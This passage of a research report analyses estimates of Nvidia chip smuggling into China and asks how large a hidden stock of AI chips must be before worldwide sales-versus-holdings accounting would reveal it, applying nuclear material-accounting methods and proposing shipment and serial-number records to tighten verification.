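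For 2025 it widened the range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had restricted the H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to turn to smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in those months, and that a single company, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million worth.

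This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It could count some chips twice, since a chip that one vendor sells to another appears in both vendors' volumes. Vendors also have a reason to exaggerate their stock when a potential customer or a reporter asks about it.

Dividing smugglers' revenue by Nvidia's price would overestimate the number of chips diverted, because smuggled chips sell at a markup. In one reported order, 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 each, well above what Nvidia or a server maker would have charged. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are up to twice server makers' prices.

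### Combining the two routes

Epoch AI's published combined median is 660,000. This is closer to 700,000 than to the diversion route's 530,000, even though Epoch AI gives that route more weight because indictments contain specific quantities.

This happens because Epoch AI draws one total from each route in every run of the simulation and averages the two. Both routes occasionally produce very high totals, which pull up many of the averages. Averaging also makes the result look more certain, because a high total from one route is often averaged with an ordinary one from the other. The combined interval starts at 290,000 H100e, above the low end of either route.

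That gain in certainty would be justified if the routes' errors were independent, but the routes share evidence. Five of the cases on the diversion list also appear on the resale list, and the servers in the Financial Times report may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment. If Epoch AI had instead picked one route at random in each run, the low end of the interval would have been between 180,000 and 230,000 H100e and the high end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. That wider interval seems to reflect the evidence better.

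Epoch AI also divides its annual totals into quarters, but it bases the 2024 split on H100 production one quarter earlier. The rise during that year is therefore not an observed trend in smuggling.

### How independent are the estimates?

Epoch AI compared its medians with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk.

| Period | CNAS or ChinaTalk, chips | Epoch AI, chips | CNAS or ChinaTalk, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
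|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the two-year medians. The 452,000 in the H100e column is ChinaTalk's published total, which counts each 2024 chip as one H100e.

Over the two years, Epoch AI estimates 23 percent more chips than CNAS but 47 percent more computing power, so much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS does, and more Blackwells in 2025. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report both mention Blackwells, so Epoch AI's assumption for 2025 is probably more accurate.

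The similar chip counts are much weaker evidence than they would be if the three estimates came from separate investigations. ChinaTalk used CNAS's result for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. CNAS's model also inspired Epoch AI's resale model, which uses CNAS's ranges for vendors and volumes. All three rely on much the same newspaper investigations, so if vendors misled the reporters in 2024, every estimate contains that error.

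### Which estimates use sales figures?

None of the smuggling estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI uses dollar figures only within individual cases, for example to convert the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers into about 80,000 chips. The estimates therefore don't show that comparing vendor revenue with known holdings can detect smuggling, but an inspector could use them as an outside check on such a comparison.

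SemiAnalysis has come closest to making the kind of chip balance an inspector would draw up, although it uses shipments instead of revenue. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that countries early in the supply chain consistently ship many more chips than SemiAnalysis can find in data centers outside China. They conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

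SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts could represent very different numbers of chips, depending on the power assumed per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies 1,000 watts each. CoreWeave's average of 1,472 watts per chip gives about 1 million. The ratio for Oracle's Abilene campus gives about 520,000 Blackwells, or 1.3 million H100e. These totals are above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis's figure probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

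Outsiders can't verify the balance because much of SemiAnalysis's data is available only to paying subscribers. The firm may also have missed data centers. Other researchers can place less than half of the world's AI computing power in known buildings, so a chip without a known data center is not necessarily in China. But trade statistics support the claim that many servers took this route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

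### Claims stated as a share of Nvidia's revenue

Culper Research made the best-known claim of this kind in May 2026. It believes that China drove "over 20%" of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, through illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. *A Short Seller Says China Drove “Over 20%” of Nvidia’s Compute Sales* (Estrada, 2026) reports that this revenue was $162.4 billion, so the claim amounts to at least $32.5 billion.

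Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares, and its founder, Christian Lamarco, says he does not do his work as a public good, according to The Straits Times' *This trader raised alarm about Nvidia’s China entanglements months ago* (2026). Nvidia's shares later fell, but only after the company's board had begun investigating Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, so the fall is not evidence that the 20 percent figure was right.

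The main shipments that Culper documents total about $7.4 billion, less than a quarter of the $32.5 billion it claims, and some took place before fiscal 2026. Maher's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* lists them: $4.6 billion of imports by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and about $260 million of equipment for Novagate Cloud, which also operates in Malaysia.

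Culper supports a higher share by citing a former Nvidia employee who thought that 20 to 40 percent of the data-center business remained Chinese in practice. An analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson had separately estimated that at least 25 percent of Nvidia's chips ultimately served Chinese demand. Maher treats these figures as a range of opinions, which seems right because neither figure shows which customers received the chips.

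*Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Faces $200 Billion Revenue Question* (Scott, 2026) reports an even larger claim by Ram Parmeshwaran, founder of the investment firm Octarian Capital. He estimates that 25 to 30 percent of Nvidia's sales go to "China and affiliated countries" and thinks these sales could exceed $200 billion a year by 2027.

Octarian has not owned Nvidia shares for 12 to 18 months, partly because Parmeshwaran worries about how much Nvidia depends on OpenAI. The firm doesn't lose money directly if its estimate alarms investors, but a fall in the share price would make its decision look better. Scott doesn't explain how the estimate was made or list the affiliated countries. If they include Malaysia and Singapore, Octarian may be counting chips that stay there and serve customers with no connection to China.

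Octarian also applies its percentage to a larger base than Culper does, because it counts all of Nvidia's sales, including networking equipment and gaming cards. That percentage of Nvidia's $215.9 billion total revenue in fiscal 2026 would be $54 billion to $65 billion.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases imply server makers' prices of about $31,000 and $34,000 per chip. At the midpoint of $32,500, those 280,000 chips were worth $9.1 billion, or 5.6 percent of fiscal 2026 compute revenue.

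| Estimate | What it counts | Value | Share of compute revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end (110,000 chips) | Smuggled chips | $3.6 billion | 2% |
| Epoch AI, median (280,000) | Smuggled chips | $9.1 billion | 6% |
| Epoch AI, high end (751,000) | Smuggled chips | $24.4 billion | 15% |
| Culper | Smuggled chips and sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries | over $32.5 billion | over 20% |
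| Octarian | All sales to China and "affiliated countries" | $54–65 billion | 33–40%, if all of it were compute |

The shares for Epoch AI are probably a little high, because server makers' prices include parts that Nvidia doesn't sell. Even so, the high end of Epoch AI's interval is well below Culper's figure. The two estimates can be compatible, because Epoch AI counts only chips that entered China, while Culper also counts chips that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia.

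ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers can remotely use 1.03 million H100e of computing power abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and suspected data centers, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and then allowed for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk considers this its most uncertain estimate.

If all 1.03 million H100e came from Blackwell chips at $37,200 per chip, the chips would have cost about $15 billion. Adding that to Epoch AI's median gives $24 billion, or 15 percent of compute revenue. The difference in definition could therefore explain up to about two thirds of the gap between Epoch AI and Culper. It probably explains less, because customers abroad must have bought some of those chips before fiscal 2026.

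Some of the rest may be H20s. Nvidia legally sold at least $4 billion of these chips to China early in fiscal 2026, and Culper does not make clear whether its share includes them.

Epoch AI's definition is the relevant one for an agreement that limits chips by location. An inspector who treated Culper's 20 percent as missing hardware would search China for billions of dollars of chips that were never in the country.

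Grunewald, who worked on CNAS's estimate, estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply about the same share, 52 percent. Epoch AI's median implies that smuggled chips alone make up roughly a third of the computing power inside China, a total that excludes rented chips.

Legal imports have barely changed this balance. The US government has allowed sales of H200s to China since December 2025, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have reached the mainland.

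Rented chips may become less important because the November rule on remote access gives cloud companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

### Nvidia's changing position

For most of this period Nvidia maintained that it had found no smuggling. Senator Warren collected its statements in a June 2026 letter to the company's general counsel and audit committee chair (Senate Banking Committee (2026)). Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that Jensen Huang saw no evidence of AI chip diversion, and in November 2025 that he had again denied diversion. On the day of the second report, the Justice Department announced arrests over the export of AI technology to China. According to Culper, Nvidia also said it had repeatedly sampled data centers around the world and "found no diversion".

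In April 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. His statement covers only what Nvidia sells in China, so it could be nearly true even if smugglers brought in hundreds of thousands of chips that Nvidia had sold elsewhere. For the same reason, as Estrada points out, Nvidia's report that Hopper shipments to China were less than 1 percent of data-center revenue doesn't refute Culper.

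Evidence from inside China made the denial harder to defend. In late November 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had traced a rack of GB300s at a Chinese data center to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte.

Huang changed his position at the Senate hearing on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When Warren asked about his earlier denials, he said they had not been lies, because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. That defence covers only one customer, but the denials Warren quoted were about AI chips in general.

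Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. This could be true under any of the published estimates, because it depends on what Nvidia believed about its customers, not on where the chips went. His acknowledgment confirms that smuggling happens, but he gave no number that could help an inspector choose between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

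## How large must a hidden stock be before the totals reveal it?

Comparing worldwide sales with declared holdings at the end of 2025 would have reliably revealed a hidden stock only if it contained about 3.9 million H100e or more. That is a fifth of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and six times Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers took to China. The figure comes from applying a nuclear inspection method to the errors in the chip balance.

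### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether nuclear plants still have all the material that their books say they should. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, an entry based on the IAEA's glossary, gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. The chip balance has the same form, with declared holdings in place of PE.

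If a plant handles countable items, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For bulk material such as powders or liquids, MUF is almost never zero because every measurement is slightly off. Chips are countable, but an analyst who works out sales from revenue is measuring them indirectly, so the worldwide chip balance will almost never be zero either.

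Inspectors therefore judge the MUF against its standard error, written σ, which is the typical size of the error in the whole balance. If the errors in the four lines are independent, they combine like this:

σ(MUF) = √(σ(PB)² + σ(X)² + σ(Y)² + σ(PE)²)

The invented country in the first chip balance had a gap of 50,000 H100e. Suppose the standard errors were 30,000 for its opening stock, 40,000 for the chips it acquired and 10,000 for those it retired or sold, and that inspectors counted the declared chips exactly. The combined standard error would be about 51,000. An honest country would show a gap of 50,000 or more about one time in six, so the gap is weak evidence of hidden chips.

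The formula's result is too small when the errors tend to run in the same direction. If the analyst used the same wrong price for the opening stock and the year's purchases, those two errors would add up to 70,000 instead of partly canceling to 50,000.

### False alarms and missed cheating

An inspector has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. An honest country's gaps scatter around zero. If they follow a normal distribution, 5 percent will exceed 1.645σ, so an alarm set at that level has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

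A country that hides chips shifts all its possible gaps upward by the number hidden. For the inspector to catch it 95 percent of the time, only 5 percent of those gaps can fall below the alarm level, so the hidden stock must exceed that level by another 1.645σ:

Detection threshold = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Other choices give other thresholds.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of detection | Hidden stock needed |
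|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 2.5σ |
| 5% | 50% | 1.6σ |
| 5% | 95% | 3.3σ |
| 1% | 95% | 4.0σ |
| 0.1% | 95% | 4.7σ |

A 5 percent false-alarm rate is high for an accusation between states. Inspectors who checked 50 honest countries once a year would wrongly suspect two or three each year. Nuclear accounting systems usually set the alarm at two to three standard errors, which raises the detection threshold to between 3.6σ and 4.6σ.

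Analysts often publish 90 percent intervals instead of standard errors. Such an interval extends 1.645σ on either side of the estimate, so its full width equals the 3.29σ threshold. If an analyst is 90 percent sure that a company owns between 500,000 and 600,000 H100e, the company would have to hide about 100,000 H100e before the check would reliably detect the hidden chips.

The IAEA had to choose such numbers too. In 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed values for the chance of detection, the false-alarm rate, the time allowed for detection and the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not as requirements.

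In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet those goals at plants that process large amounts of plutonium, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a standard error of 1 percent, the threshold would be about 260 kilograms, enough for many bombs. The worldwide stock of AI chips is also very large, so a small percentage error in the total can conceal a dangerous number of chips.

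### Finding 660,000 H100e would take 1 percent accuracy

The six designers in Epoch AI's database had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. A smuggled stock of 660,000 H100e would reach the threshold only if the standard error of the whole balance were no more than about 200,000, or 1 percent of sales.

Nuclear inspectors get that kind of accuracy only in a laboratory. Nuclear Engineering International puts the uncertainty at 1 to 10 percent for measurements that leave the material intact, and at 0.1 to 1 percent for chemical analysis of samples. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for a single chip correspond to a standard error of about 25 percent. For the H100 and H200, the standard error is about 10 percent in a typical quarter of 2024.

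Two known errors show how far the worldwide total is from being accurate to within 1 percent. Nvidia's disclosures imply that it had shipped 460,000 more Blackwells by October 2025 than Epoch AI's revenue model estimates. Epoch's figures for Oracle's Abilene site imply that each Blackwell has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, or 2.5 H100e. Its list of smuggling cases implies about the same ratio. Epoch lists Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips as 80 percent B200s and 111,000 H100e in total. Subtracting 10,000 H100e for the 10,000 Hoppers leaves 101,000 for the 40,000 B200s.

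This agreement shows only that Epoch AI is consistent. The conversion factor also depends on the version of the chip. Epoch AI notes that Blackwells in rack systems are rated 10 percent higher than standalone ones, which would be worth about 2.3 H100e each. The missing Blackwells therefore amount to between 1.05 million and 1.15 million H100e.

The model also overcounted Hoppers by about 300,000, which reduces its net undercount to roughly 850,000 H100e. That is still more than the median estimate for smuggling. The world's chip owners could have left that much out of their declarations, and their declared total would still have matched the model's.

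An inspector who used Nvidia's totals instead of the model would still face a large rounding error. The "4 million" Hoppers could be 3.5 million to 4.5 million, and the "6 million" Blackwell dies could be 2.75 million to 3.25 million chips. The lowest and highest combinations differ by 2.25 million H100e.

The other known error was double counting. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimates of chip ownership because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so they were counted under both Oracle and "Other". This had inflated "Other", and the overall total, by around 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent. An inspector who compared the uncorrected total with honest declarations would have found a gap of around 1 million H100e even though no chips were hidden.

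The correction brought the ownership total into line with Epoch AI's separate sales total, so analysts can find such mistakes by comparing the two. But published intervals don't account for these mistakes, because the simulations vary only the input prices and shares and don't include the possibility of a coding error, such as subtracting the wrong quantity.

### An error budget for the world total

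The error budget below lists each source of error in the balance at the end of 2025, with its standard error. It assumes that about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were Nvidia's. Several entries are judgements, which are explained after the table.

| Source of error | Assumption | Standard error, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of Nvidia chips | 7% for each generation | 700,000 |
| Mix of generations | $10 billion under the wrong generation | 300,000 |
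| Software and cloud fees | 95–99% of compute revenue is hardware | 150,000 |
| Other designers' chips | 10% of 7 million H100e | 700,000 |
| Timing of deliveries | Two weeks | 500,000 |
| Finished chips in Nvidia's inventory | 5–15% of inventory value | 250,000 |
| Retirements | A third of the chips sold in 2022 | 100,000 |
| Owner shares | Cancel in a world total | 0 |
| Combined | If all are independent | 1.2 million |

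Epoch AI's price range for the B200 implies a standard error of about 7 percent if the range is treated as a 90 percent interval. The range for Hoppers in 2024 gives almost the same result.

The estimated total depends on how an analyst divides revenue between chip generations. A billion dollars buys about 35,000 H100e as H100s at $28,200 each, but 67,000 as B200s at $37,200 each, so each billion assigned to the wrong generation changes the total by about 32,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of Hopper revenue is $26 billion above Nvidia's rounded figure, so an error of $10 billion is plausible.

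Together, the first three lines give a standard error of about 780,000 H100e for Nvidia's chips. The net error against Nvidia's disclosures was 850,000, so the error budget seems about right for these chips.

**Other designers.** The 10 percent is generous to the analyst, given how far off Epoch AI's early estimates for Trainium2 and the TPU were.

The check is sensitive to timing. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was $62.3 billion. If 80 percent of that paid for compute, at $39,400 per Blackwell, Nvidia delivered about 3.2 million H100e in 13 weeks, or almost 250,000 a week. Misjudging the average delay between Nvidia's sale and the owner's declaration by one week would therefore shift the total by more than the 200,000 H100e of error allowed when looking for a hidden stock of 660,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's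 stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, a month-old declaration would be about 9 percent too low.

Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, much of it probably parts and unfinished chips. Companies generally value inventory at cost, and Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make. If finished Blackwells made up 5 to 15 percent of the inventory's value, they would amount to 400,000 to 1.2 million H100e. Dividing the full $21 billion by the cost of a B200 gives 3.3 million chips, and dividing it by the selling price gives about 560,000, but neither count is right because both treat the whole inventory as finished chips. The inventory can be left out if the agreement covers only chips that the vendor has sold.

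Even if owners had scrapped every A100 that Nvidia sold in the fiscal year to January 2023, the total would fall by less than 2 percent. Nvidia's compute revenue that year was $11.3 billion, which paid for roughly 900,000 A100s, equivalent to 280,000 H100s. Retirements will lower the total more as owners begin scrapping the millions of Hoppers sold in 2023 and 2024, since Epoch AI expects chips to last about three to six years.

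If an analyst puts Meta's share of Nvidia's chips two percentage points too high, some other owner's share is too low, and the world total doesn't change. The error matters when an inspector subtracts known owners' chips from the total to find the residual, because each point is about 130,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that errors in the owners' estimates may be correlated, because all of them depend on the same uncertain total. If that total were 7 percent too high, the estimates for all five hyperscalers would be too high, by about 550,000 H100e combined.

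With a combined standard error of 1.2 million, the threshold is about 3.9 million H100e. The standard error doesn't account for bookkeeping mistakes or for designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, whose chips could add as much as 10 percent to the world's computing power. A state that got its secret stock from one of those designers would leave no gap in the totals.

### Which errors average out?

Errors in different quarters may partly cancel over four years, but not enough to meet the 1 percent target. If 16 equal quarters each had an independent error of 7 percent, the error in their total would be 1.75 percent. But sales have grown so fast that the latest quarters make up most of the total. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, the errors cancel only about as well as they would over eight equal quarters, which leaves an error of 2.4 percent in the most favorable case.

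Timing errors do not build up from year to year. A server on a ship on 31 December is in a data center by March, so the next balance includes it. Errors from spreading fiscal quarters over calendar quarters also cancel, because the chips an analyst takes out of one quarter go into the next.

Price errors mostly persist because Epoch AI uses the same price range for a chip for a year or more, so an error in the range shifts every quarter's estimate in the same direction. Errors in the assumed share of software revenue and the number of H100e per chip also persist, as does the omission of small designers. A check that starts from something other than price can expose such errors. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes one such check, which compares the memory, packaging and silicon that the estimated chips would have needed with outside estimates of what the industry supplied.

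Persistent errors matter less when an inspector compares each balance with the previous one. If declarations equal 95 percent of expected holdings for three years and then drop to 88 percent, a constant price error cannot explain the drop. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* also treats nuclear balances as a sequence, and shows that a given shift in the average is easier to detect when the standard deviation is smaller. But a state that has hidden the same share of its chips from the start would produce no shift.

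### One country or one company

The threshold is smaller for smaller totals. By the end of 2025, China had acquired about 1.15 million H100e through recorded channels, with about 400,000 from Nvidia, 710,000 from Huawei and 35,000 from Cambricon. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for Huawei are 110,000 H100e wide for 2024 and 170,000 wide for 2025. If the Nvidia figure is uncertain by 20 percent either way, the combined interval is about 260,000 H100e wide, so a hidden stock would have to be about that large before the total revealed it.

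That is probably too optimistic, because the lowest outside figure for Huawei's 2025 output is at least 380,000 H100e below Epoch AI's estimate, which puts it far below Epoch's interval.

A check on China would not reveal 660,000 smuggled H100e, even though that is well above the threshold of 260,000, because China's expected holdings never included those chips. The check could reveal only chips that China had bought openly or made itself and then left out of its declaration.

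For smuggled chips, it is more useful to compare two records of the same trade, such as China's and Malaysia's figures for the servers traded between them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reads the $3.2 billion gap between those figures as consistent with smuggling on that scale. At $32,500 per chip, that would buy about 98,000 chips, or 98,000 H100e if all were H100s and 246,000 H100e if all were Blackwells. A worldwide comparison would almost certainly miss a gap of that size. It is visible here because the two countries' figures should be nearly equal, although differences in how they classify goods could explain part of it.

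Estimates of each country's share of the world's chips are less precise. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. One percentage point of 20 million H100e is 200,000, so a hidden stock of 660,000 would stand out only if the standard error of China's share were no more than one point.

Hidden stock is easier still to detect at a single company with good disclosures. Epoch AI's interval for the chips CoreWeave had in use at the end of 2025 is 47,000 H100e wide, so the threshold is 6 percent of the company's stock. The true threshold is probably higher, because Epoch AI's cross-check from power capacity differs from its main estimate by just as much.

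The inspector must also know which chips the declaration is supposed to cover. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's total at 852,000 H100e, including chips waiting for a data center to open. If CoreWeave had to declare every chip it owned but the inspector expected only those in use, the company could leave out 71,000 H100e and appear to have declared everything.

### The larger stock of 2026

Sales have since made a hidden stock harder to detect in the worldwide total. If they keep growing at their recent rate, the total will pass 40 million H100e by the end of 2026. The detection threshold will double if the relative error stays at 6 percent.

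| Stock | Size, H100e | Standard error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 1.2 million | 3.9 million |
| World, end of 2026 | 40 million | 2.4 million | 7.9 million |
| China, recorded channels, end of 2025 | 1.15 million | 80,000 | 260,000 |
| CoreWeave, in use, end of 2025 | 781,000 | 14,000 | 47,000 |

The error from timing grows even faster, because it depends on current sales rather than the whole stock. If vendors add 25 million H100e in 2026, they will deliver about 8.5 million in the last quarter, or 650,000 a week. One week's uncertainty about delivery dates would then create an error as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

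Better counts of the chips in data centers would not solve this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, across 86 sites. Even if inspectors counted every chip at those sites exactly, they would be subtracting that count from an uncertain sales total, so the difference would still be as uncertain as the total.

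### What size of reserve would matter?

In December 2025, the worldwide threshold was more than eight times the size of the largest AI data center. That site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. By May 2026 the largest site was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100e, and Epoch AI projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million in July. A threshold of 7.9 million would be about seven times the projected size of Colossus 2.

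A state could therefore equip a secret data center as large as any in the world, and the worldwide balance would probably not reveal it. Estimated smuggling is already on this scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025 and equates them to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Much smaller reserves could matter under some agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. If a state hid 10,000 H100e, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 percent to 5.1 percent.

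A freeze on new chips would lower the threshold for the 2025 stock only from 3.9 million to about 3.6 million H100e. The timing error would disappear within months, but the errors in estimating the existing stock would remain. A state that planned to cheat would therefore do best to build its hidden stock before the agreement took effect.

### What a weak test can still do

A check can be useful even if it misses some violations, because it limits how much a state can safely hide. At $37,200 per B200, a reserve of 3.9 million H100e would cost about $58 billion, and a state that built one would very probably be caught. A state that hid 2 million H100e would have a roughly even chance of being caught.

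The inspector can also set a lower alarm threshold if an alarm leads only to questions and visits. The table shows the chance that the worldwide balance for 2025 would raise an alarm at two thresholds. The first three rows correspond to the low end, median and high end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

| Hidden stock, H100e | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 8% | 27% |
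| 660,000 | 14% | 39% |
| 1.6 million | 38% | 69% |
| 2 million | 51% | 80% |
| 3.9 million | 95% | 99% |

A 20 percent false-alarm rate is reasonable if an alarm only leads the inspector to ask vendors for their largest unexplained orders, but it would be unacceptable if each alarm led to sanctions. The inspector can then check balances for single buyers and trade routes, which can reveal far smaller hidden stocks. A comparison of that kind revealed Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips.

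A weak test is also more useful when combined with others. If the balance had a 14 percent chance of revealing a reserve and a whistleblower program had an independent 50 percent chance, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one of them revealed it. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They treat open-source information as a less robust supplement, which seems the right role for a check built on company accounts.

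One weakness of the reply is that a state can do the same arithmetic and keep its reserve below the threshold. It may even know the estimate's errors better than the inspector does. If a state declares honestly in the first year and then sees the inspector's estimate, it learns how far off the estimate is. If the estimate is 100,000 H100e too low and the price assumptions stay the same, the state can leave out 100,000 the following year and show no gap. An inspector could make this harder by keeping the estimates secret, but the company accounts and Epoch AI's model are public.

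## Which records would make the comparison reliable?

Vendors, server makers and data-center owners already keep most of the records an inspector would need, but publish very few of them. If every vendor reported what it shipped and when, the detection threshold for the world total at the end of 2025 would fall from 3.9 million H100e to less than 1 million. Lists of serial numbers would help even more, because an inspector could look for particular chips instead of comparing totals. A state that makes its own chips could still keep some of them out of every record.

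### How far would each record lower the threshold?

The table shows how the error budget for the world total changes as records are added one at a time, assuming each record is exact and covers every chip.

| Record added | Error it removes | Standard error left, H100e | Threshold, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2 million | 3.9 million |
| Nvidia's shipments by model | Prices, product mix, software revenue | 900,000 | 3.0 million |
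| Other designers' shipments by model | Estimates of their sales | 570,000 | 1.9 million |
| Delivery dates from vendors and server makers | Timing | 270,000 | 890,000 |
| Nvidia's stock of finished chips | Inventory | 100,000 | 330,000 |
| Records of retired chips | Retirements | close to 0 | close to 0 |

**Unit shipments by model** would replace the price estimate, which is the weakest part of the revenue method. Nvidia's figures alone would lower the detection threshold by only about a quarter, because the errors for other designers and for delivery dates would remain. To reliably detect a hidden stock of 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, an inspector would also need to know how many finished chips Nvidia held in inventory. The shipment lists would have to distinguish versions of the same chip, because their computing power can differ.

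**Ship-to ledgers** record the date, product, quantity and address of each delivery. Apart from the dates, they would add little to a world total, which doesn't depend on where chips are delivered. They would be most useful in the balance for a single country, where they would replace regional revenue tables that assign sales by billing location or head office.

A vendor's sales records often stop at the server factory, so the inspector also needs **resale records** from server makers and distributors. Each company in the supply chain knows whom it sold to, so an inspector with access to all of their records could join them together. Nvidia alone may not be able to track its chips that far. Jensen Huang told the Senate that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer" and that the supply chain was too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times.

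**Fixed-asset registers** are a company's accounting records of its long-lived property, usually with the cost and purchase date of each item. With them, an inspector would not have to guess how much of a buyer's capex went on chips. For Meta in 2025, that guess and the uncertain price produced a range of 440,000 to 700,000 Blackwells. But an accountant may enter a whole rack as one item, so the inspector would also need the invoices to work out how many chips each item contains.

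**Records of retired chips** matter least today but will matter more as the chips in use get older. A list of their serial numbers, signed by someone who watched the chips being destroyed, would be much better evidence than the owner's own count of them.

### Matching serial numbers on one order

Suppose a vendor sells B200 chips to a server maker for $140 million. The server maker builds them into eight-chip servers, which it sells to a cloud company and a university.

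An analyst who knows only the revenue must estimate the price per chip. Dividing the revenue by Epoch AI's price range for the B200, $33,000 to $42,000, gives between 3,333 and 4,242 chips, with a central estimate of about 3,760. The two buyers together declare 3,960 chips, 200 more than the central estimate, so the analyst has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

The vendor delivered 4,000 chips at $35,000 each and has their serial numbers, which an inspector can compare with the other companies' records.

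| Where the serial numbers appear | Chips |
|---|---|
| Vendor's list of deliveries to the server maker | 4,000 |
| Vendor's list of faulty chips returned | − 8 |
| University's register | − 152 |
| Cloud company's register, main data center | − 3,760 |
| Cloud company's register, second site | − 32 |
| Cloud company's register, away for repair | − 16 |
| On no register | 32 |

The server maker's records show that the last 32 chips left its factory in four servers sold to the cloud company, so the inspector knows which company to ask and which servers to look for. The explanation could be innocent, such as a clerk forgetting to register a delivery. The price estimate could not have revealed the gap because its range was 909 chips wide.

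When the lists match, comparing them can't expose a false entry. If the cloud company had registered all 3,840 chips it bought, including the 32 it no longer had, the lists would agree. Inspectors would then have to visit, but they would not need to check every chip. If they picked 300 serial numbers at random from the server maker's list and asked to see those chips, they would have a 93 percent chance of picking at least one of the 32.

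Drawing the sample from the seller's list tests both whether the cloud company's register is complete and whether its entries are true. A sample drawn from the register could never include a chip the company had left out.

A printed serial number is weak proof of a chip's identity because it can be copied. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger method in which a chip holds a secret key and uses it to answer servers in known places. The time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. The method would reveal only the chip's general location and would not require a visit. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

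### What researchers have proposed

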